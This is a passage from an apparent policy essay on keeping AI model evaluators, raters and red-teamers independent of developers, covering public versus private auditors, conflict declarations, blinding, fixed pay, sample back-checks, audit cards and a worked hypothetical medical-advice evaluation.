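Those legal powers are often missing. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that these agreements are voluntary and that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary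 point of contact" in government. An inspector who needs the company's consent has some of the same reasons to be agreeable as a private evaluator.

In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way calls for compulsory vetting and compares it with the approval that other products affecting Americans' health and safety need before release. Leicht, in *Send Them In*, proposes keeping a few inspectors from a third-party organisation inside each company permanently, with government backing. They could read internal messages and question executives while the company was still training a model, when problems might be easier to prevent than just before launch. After years in the same office, however, they might grow too close to the staff.

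Public inspectors also depend on politicians. A government may want a favourable report on a company it sees as a national champion, or an unfavourable one on a company it is quarrelling with. In 2026, days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to it, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the danger and said it had seen almost none of the evidence, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece by Fathom in the Washington Examiner. Fathom campaigns for private verification, so it has an interest in criticising government control, but outsiders did lack a neutral assessment that could settle the dispute.

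Secrecy makes political influence harder to detect. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the White House's framework for evaluating advanced models would hide the criteria and the reasons for decisions, and that nobody knew who the evaluators were. In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Some tests of hacking or weapons skills have to stay secret, but a government could still publish who did the work and how it handled conflicts of interest.

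Governments may also struggle to hire enough experts. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US could need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, as it needs for nuclear safety and life sciences. Salary caps make hiring harder when developers want the same people.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) suggests having existing research centres that the US government funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers' money. The paper estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first; at that rate, the later annual cost would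 be roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation.

The annual cost is small compared with what developers spend. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, one of the largest companies could cover all of it with its contribution to the industry fund. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding the experts and protecting them from pressure.

The research centres would have ties to the government instead. The Department of Defense would fund and assign their work, and the head of the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, would still decide which models counted as especially capable. Using the centres would at least separate the testers from the official who makes that decision.

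### Dividing the work

Public and private auditors could divide the work. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the safety tests that need the deepest access to a model. Private auditors, under public supervision, could check a developer's management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. This would limit the most sensitive information to people with security clearances, and leave more routine work to firms that could grow quickly.

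A compulsory fund could pay for both. Insurance could add a financial penalty for accidents, and insurers could use the fund's reports instead of commissioning separate audits from people the developer recommended.

Developers could give up some control before all of this is in place. Before an audit, a developer could deposit the fee with an outside body, which would pick an evaluator at random from a list of qualified ones. The outside body would have to write the list, because a developer could fill its own with lenient evaluators. The developer would also have to agree in advance to publish the result. Otherwise, it could keep an unfavorable audit private and ask for another draw.

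## How can raters and red-teamers be kept separate from the developer?

An independently chosen auditor may still have to rely on raters and red-teamers whom the developer recruited. Seven rules would make these people more independent. The table shows the tie to the developer that each rule addresses, its main drawback, and how far people have tested and adopted it.

| Rule | Tie it addresses | Main cost | Known tests | Use so far |
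|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate people for training and testing | Raters may favour habits they helped to teach | Fewer experts to choose from | Yes, on older language datasets | Sometimes |
| Declaration of recent work for any AI developer | Past clients and hoped-for jobs | Paperwork and some privacy | None for raters | Established on medical panels, mostly a proposal for raters |
| Recruitment by someone other than the developer | The developer can pick people who share its taste | Time and security checks | Only for pollution auditors, together with other reforms | Mostly a proposal |
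| Hidden model identity | Loyalty to a company, or dislike of one | Preparing the answers | Yes, mainly in medicine | Common |
| Pay unrelated to the verdict | Fear of losing money or work | Another way to catch careless raters | None on its own | Fixed or hourly pay is common, but protection of future work is a proposal |
| A route to report pressure | Hints from the developer or vendor | Investigating complaints | None for raters | A proposal for most contractors |
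| Published facts about the raters | Any tie that readers should know about | Some privacy | Only for disclosure in general | Patchy |

### Separate people for training and testing

A model can learn the habits of the people who write its training data, then do well on a test written by the same people. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) measured this in three datasets written by crowdworkers. In one of them, a set of science questions called OpenBookQA, one person wrote 24% of the examples, and a language model learned to recognise that person's work fairly reliably.

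The researchers then trained a model on questions from most of the OpenBookQA writers and tested it on questions from five others. They did this with five different groups. Each time, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than when they split the questions at random.

To check whether the five writers had simply asked harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved some questions by individual writers who had contributed many from the test data into the training data. In OpenBookQA and one other dataset, accuracy on each writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had struggled mostly because it was unfamiliar with the writer. In the largest dataset, with about 400,000 examples from 380 people, the same change made little difference. The researchers recommend that nobody contribute to both training and test data.

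Those crowdworkers wrote whole sentences, whereas a rater who only picks the better of two answers reveals less about their habits. The held-out raters for InstructGPT, for example, judged it much as the training raters did. Separation is still an easy precaution when raters are plentiful, but it is hard in a specialty where 240 of a vendor's 300 experts have already produced training data for the developer, leaving only 60.

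If that vendor ignored the rule and picked 20 of the 300 at random for a test, about 16 would have helped to train the model. Outsiders would struggle to notice this overlap because, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets open to researchers do not reliably identify raters, and detailed records of who received which tasks are often missing.

Hiring a second vendor helps only if it employs different people. *TransEvalnia* (2025), a study of AI-written assessments of translations, bought ratings from an American translation company and a Japanese data company. The first assigned five professional translators and the second assigned two. But each company received a different random selection of items, so the study could not compare their ratings of the same item. To rule out shared workers, a third party could compare coded versions of the vendors' payroll records without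 learning anyone's name.

### Declarations and outside recruitment

A declaration should cover recent work for every AI developer, because a rater who has spent months with a competitor's model may also be biased. Raters could list their paid AI work over the past year, along with shares, close relatives' jobs and pending job applications. The evaluator could then exclude people with the most serious conflicts and sort the rest into groups.

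These declarations would need checking. Vendors could compare them with their own records and confidentially name any clients that the raters do not know about or have promised not to reveal.

A university, professional association or outside evaluator could recruit the raters. The developer could ask for qualifications, such as a licence to practise medicine, without choosing the individuals. Recruiting for difficult tasks takes a lot of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well models do professional tasks, required the experts who wrote its tasks to have at least four years' experience and to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

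OpenAI recruited the expert graders for a comparison that included its own models, yet they ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 first, judging 47.6% of its work to be at least as good as a human professional's. This is evidence against strong favouritism towards OpenAI, but only a panel recruited by someone else could reveal a smaller bias.

Recruiting outsiders achieves less if the developer still writes the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues distinguish the people who decide what counts as harm and how to measure it from those who contribute tasks or data within that framework. A hundred independently recruited raters have little influence if the developer's rules leave out the most common fault.

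### Hiding which model wrote an answer

Raters who do not know which company made a model cannot deliberately favour that company. Medicine has the best evidence on this practice, called blinding. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of its effects. Three of those studies compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials, 83 trials in all. Unblinded assessors made treatments look better, with odds ratios typically 0.86 times those of blinded assessors. If blinded assessors found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome to 80% of their usual level, unblinded assessors would typically find a cut to about 69%.

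The effect of blinding seems to depend on how much judgment the assessor uses. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no average difference in studies that combined objective and subjective outcomes. But in a study of subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio was 0.64, with a wide margin of error. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is usually subjective, so blinding should be especially useful for that task.

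Labels can also change judgments of text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared human and AI versions of a story in various literary styles. For the "abusive" style, 45% chose the AI version when the labels were correct and 67% when the researchers had swapped them. Only about 30 people saw each version of the labels, and in some styles the effect was reversed. AI judges reacted more strongly to the same swap, with the share choosing the AI version rising from 5% to 72%. AI judges also respond to company names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% when the labels were false.

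Raters can sometimes tell which model produced an output even when its name has been removed. For GDPval, OpenAI removed the models' names from the filenames but did not change the outputs' style or content. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell five chatbots apart. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when another model had rephrased or translated the answers. The program learned from 10,000 examples from each chatbot, so a person would probably do worse. But experience helps people too. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had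 five frequent users judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or an AI, and the majority vote was wrong on only one. Recognising a particular company's model is harder, but someone who has spent months training it may be able to do it.

Evaluators can make it harder for raters to recognize which model produced a piece of work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which used an AI judge on GDPval tasks, first passed all the work through the same software to remove identifying details. Removing more of the style could distort the result, because users care about presentation. Claude's strengths in GDPval included formatting and slide layout, so it might not have placed first if the work had been judged as plain text.

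A simpler precaution is to ask raters afterwards which model they think wrote each answer. If they are comparing two models and guess correctly about half the time, that suggests the blinding worked. If they guess correctly 80% of the time, the evaluator could compare their verdicts on the answers they recognised with their verdicts on the rest. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) acknowledges that its raters could probably recognise some machine translations. The study reduced the risk of bias by mixing human and machine transcripts and giving raters detailed scoring criteria.

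### Pay and pressure

Paying raters a fixed fee removes the most direct reward for a favourable verdict. *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of methods for testing AI judges, paid each of its six raters $50 whatever they decided and hid the expected answers from them. But all six were employees or interns at the researchers' company, so they may have had other reasons to want the study to succeed. The paper discloses this, so readers can take it into account.

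Raters may still worry about being chosen for the next project. A vendor could allocate follow-up work by lottery among everyone who had passed an accuracy check. The check should use questions with clear answers, such as whether a dose exceeds the recommended maximum. Red-teamers could receive a fixed fee for an agreed number of hours and keep a log of everything they tried, including failed attacks. The log would show whether they had avoided a subject.

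Raters and red-teamers also need someone outside the vendor to whom they can report a manager who hints at the desired result, and their confidentiality agreements would have to allow such reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that overly restrictive agreements can discourage even professional evaluators from raising concerns, although negotiating better terms takes time and money.

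Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body overseeing auditors review some evaluations at random, as well as those with the highest stakes and those that attract credible complaints. If the body found a conclusion unsupported, the auditor would have to do more analysis or testing at its own expense. A rater's complaint could trigger such a review, and the random reviews would be important where raters were too frightened to complain.

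### Panels with mixed ties

In some fields, every qualified expert may have worked for at least one of the main developers, and a few for all of them. An evaluator could then include people with ties to different developers and publish each group's results separately.

Medical panels already manage their members' ties to companies. A guideline on artery disease from two US heart associations, AHA/ACC (2016), lists the companies each committee member had ties to and the sections on which they did not vote. The vice-chair had an ownership or similar interest in two companies and did not vote on six sections. A panel evaluating AI systems could publish a similar list.

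If nobody suitable is free of conflicts, an evaluator could follow the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* explained in 2006 that the FDA could let an adviser with a disclosed financial conflict take part if it needed the adviser's expertise enough, after considering the type and value of the interest.

People who join a panel to balance the experts may have industry ties themselves. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' links with advocacy groups that drug companies support. An AI panel could have the same problem if it included someone from a digital rights group funded by a developer.

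A panel with equal numbers of raters from two developers can still favour one of them. Suppose half the panel has worked for developer A and favours its model by eight percentage points, while the other half has worked for developer B and favours B's by four. The combined result favours A by two points. If the evaluator publishes each group's result, readers can at least see the disagreement.

*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a planned test of AI in the African languages Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama. Native speakers would be recruited from volunteers who support the project, which the paper acknowledges is a biased selection. The results would include how well the volunteers agreed among themselves and how well all raters agreed once any academic raters were included.

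Reporting results separately for raters with and without ties to a developer has limits. Former contractors of the developer may also differ from other raters in age, country or specialty, so a gap between the groups does not prove that the ties caused it. If a group has only two or three people, one person's taste could explain the gap, and readers might be able to identify the raters.

### Repeating a sample of the ratings

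Suppose someone at a vendor secretly changes 100 ratings to favour a client. A second group of raters then repeats a random 5% of all the items. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the altered items is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

With only ten altered items, it would be about 40%. The sample has to be random, and someone outside the vendor should choose it after the ratings are final. Otherwise the vendor could alter only items outside the sample.

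Sampling an altered item is not enough, because the second group must also recognise that something is wrong. If it recognises each altered item with probability *q*, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.05*q*)¹⁰⁰

This is 92% if *q* is one half, but only 39% if *q* is one tenth. A pharmacist would probably notice if an answer with a dangerous dose got a high score, but a changed verdict on which of two reasonable answers is kinder would be much harder to recognise.

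Honest disagreement between raters makes reversed ratings harder to detect. GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. At that rate, two honest groups would disagree on about 29 of 100 items sampled from an evaluation with 2,000 ratings. If 100 of the 2,000 ratings had been reversed, the expected number of disagreements would rise only to about 31, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

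The direction of the disagreements is more informative, since honest disagreements should favour each model about equally often. But the evaluator would need to repeat roughly 500 of the 2,000 ratings for a 50% chance of seeing that they clearly favour one model. A 5% back-check is therefore good at catching false answers to factual questions, but poor at catching small changes to ratings that depend on taste.

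Repeated evaluations can also differ a great deal when nobody has cheated. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports on teams that repeated published human evaluations with new raters. In a comparison of four summarisation systems, the new raters produced the same ranking. In a comparison of six sources of rewritten text, only six of 15 pairs came out in the same order, and the original winner came last. Evaluators should therefore measure how much unconnected groups of raters normally disagree on a task before they treat disagreement as suspicious.

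The second group should work without seeing the first group's ratings, because people tend to follow suggestions. *MQM Re-Annotation* used a partial version of this safeguard. Its raters saw earlier lists of translation errors but did not know whether the lists came from themselves, a colleague or a machine.

The time needed to repeat comparisons depends on the task. OpenAI's graders made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Repeating 5% of them would add about 100 hours of expert work per model, and repeating a quarter would add about 500.

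### What a report should disclose

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report who did an evaluation and under what conditions. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and any outside review. It also states the auditors' assumptions and the limits of their findings. Evaluators can publish the card separately or include it in their main report.

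The section on integrity is the most relevant to conflicts of interest. Its questions cover how the auditors were chosen, whether a third party helped choose them, and what relationships and financial interests they have. They also cover how the auditors were paid, whether the developer has paid them before, and what their confidentiality agreements forbid.

Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025. Only three gave any details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details were mostly about people who had provided a human baseline, not the auditors. The average score for integrity was 0.15 out of 2, the lowest for any part of the card. Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background.

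These scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not mean that an evaluation was biased. One expert interviewed by Staufer and colleagues suggested that evaluators leave such details out because they lack time or think the technical details are enough. Another possible reason is that only eight of the 21 laws, guidelines and company policies in the survey required or recommended reporting on integrity.

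Some evaluators have since disclosed much more, as METR did about its free tokens and its staff's friendships, but audit cards are still a proposal. The checklist is mainly about auditors and has no separate questions about paid raters, so an evaluator would need to answer its questions on selection, conflicts and pay for raters too. Staufer and colleagues suggest grouping and anonymising personal details to protect privacy. They acknowledge that a card takes time to prepare and that readers may not be able to verify it.

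### One evaluation from recruitment to report

In a hypothetical evaluation, a nonprofit compares medical advice from models A and B, which competing developers built. Model A's developer pays the full cost in advance to an outside body. The nonprofit writes 500 questions and the scoring rules, and a medical association recruits 40 doctors and pharmacists, none of whom produced medical training data for either model.

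The recruits declare their other AI work, which vendors confirm from their payment records, and are then sorted into four groups of ten. Each question goes to one rater from each group, for a total of 2,000 ratings. The raters earn a fixed hourly fee and see the two answers in the same format and in random order.

During the second week, a rater reports that a vendor's team leader has told people to mark down answers with long warnings. The nonprofit asks all 40 raters and finds that six received this instruction. It discards their ratings and has replacements from the same groups redo the work.

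The final results are as follows.

| Raters' other AI work | Ratings | Share preferring model A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 52% |
| Developer of A only | 500 | 61% |
| Developer of B only | 500 | 49% |
| Both developers | 500 | 53% |

The combined figure is about 54%, plus or minus roughly two points, so model A would appear to win narrowly. Among raters with no other AI work, it is 52%, plus or minus about four points, which is too close to call. The group that had worked only for A's developer also guessed the models' identities correctly 80% of the time, compared with 55% for the others. Recognizing the models may therefore explain that group's stronger preference, although ten people's personal tastes could also have contributed. The nonprofit reports no clear winner and publishes all four results.

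A separate group from a hospital network repeats 100 randomly chosen ratings and disagrees with 28 of them. The original ratings had favoured A in 15 of those cases and B in 13. This near-even split is no sign of tampering, but the sample is too small to rule out a slight bias.

Two red teams search model A for dangerous advice without sharing notes. The first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including ten that the first also found, so together they have found 25. If the teams searched independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30, which leaves about five undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones.

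The developer can correct factual mistakes in the draft and ask the nonprofit to withhold prompts that would help people misuse the model, but it cannot change the results. The report includes an audit card for the nonprofit, the raters and the red-teamers. It names the medical association and vendors, gives pay rates and how many people have each kind of tie, and describes the team leader's message and the ratings it affected.
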